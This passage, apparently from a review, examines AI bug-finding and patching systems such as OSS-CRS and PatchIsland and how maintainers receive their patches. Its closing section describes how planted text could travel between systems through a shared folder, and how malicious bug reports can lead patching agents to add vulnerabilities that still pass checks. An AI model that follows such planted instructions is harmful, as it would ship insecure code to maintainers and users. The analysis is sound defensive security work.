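### What reaches maintainers

All seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge published their systems, but few outsiders could run them because they depended on a cloud environment that shut down after the final. Atlantis alone needed more than 20 virtual machines. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that runs such systems on an ordinary server. Adapting three of Atlantis's bug-finding components to the framework took one to just over four working days each.

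The researchers ran these components on eight open-source projects, for up to 24 hours and with $50 of language-model use per project. They found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them severe. A language model wrote a patch for each bug, and the framework rebuilt the program, reran the PoV and ran the project's tests. The researchers then read every patch before sending it to the maintainers.

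By publication in March 2026, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs, confirmed a fourth, and not yet responded to the other six. Chin and colleagues do not say whether the three fixes used the generated patches, or how many patches they corrected or discarded in their own review. The results are good evidence that the framework finds real bugs, but they don't show how often maintainers accept its patches.

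The maintainers of PDFBox may have accepted a patch written by PatchIsland. During the competition, PatchIsland wrote a patch for a real flaw in PDFBox that could cause an infinite loop. The maintainers later merged a patch that was identical except for one blank line. Kim and colleagues cannot tell whether someone passed on PatchIsland's patch or wrote the same one independently, but either way the agent produced code that the maintainers were willing to use.

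Maintainers have complained publicly about the volume of AI-generated reports, and Chin and colleagues cite two cases. The curl project stopped paying rewards for bug reports after AI-written submissions with unconfirmed findings overwhelmed its reviewers. Maintainers of FFmpeg, a set of video tools, criticised Google for reporting valid bugs without supplying patches, and called the reports "CVE slop".

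Attaching a patch would answer FFmpeg's complaint if the patch were correct. But if the best agent sent a maintainer ten crash-stopping patches for flaws as hard as those in PatchBench, the maintainer could expect about four to be wrong. All ten would pass a quick rerun of the PoV, so the maintainer would have to study each one.

### Untested against hostile text

These success rates come from projects that nobody had set up to deceive the agents. Iranmanesh and colleagues state that they treated the projects as trusted, and they do not claim that their prototype can confine a malicious one. PatchBench includes no planted instructions, and the PatchIsland and OSS-CRS papers describe no tests with them. Kim and colleagues call their system robust, by which they mean that it keeps running when a server or an agent fails.

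OSS-CRS has features that would limit the damage from a hijacked agent. Each system runs in its own containers and on its own network, with a separate key and spending limit for language models. Chin and colleagues introduced these mainly to share resources fairly. But the systems exchange bug reports and patches through a common folder, so text planted in one system's output might reach another.

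A patching agent has to build and run the program to test its patch, and the AI Now Institute's attack required only running a file from the library.

The stricter checks would also do little against the malicious bug reports that led other agents to write vulnerable code. Fuzzing around the PoV targets the reported flaw, and the attacking agent in P2Patch may look only for other exploits of it. Comparing outputs on harmless inputs can miss a new vulnerability, just as the projects' own tests can. A patch could therefore pass all these checks and still contain a vulnerability that the malicious report led the agent to add. To catch it, a project has to review the patch as it would any other change from a stranger.
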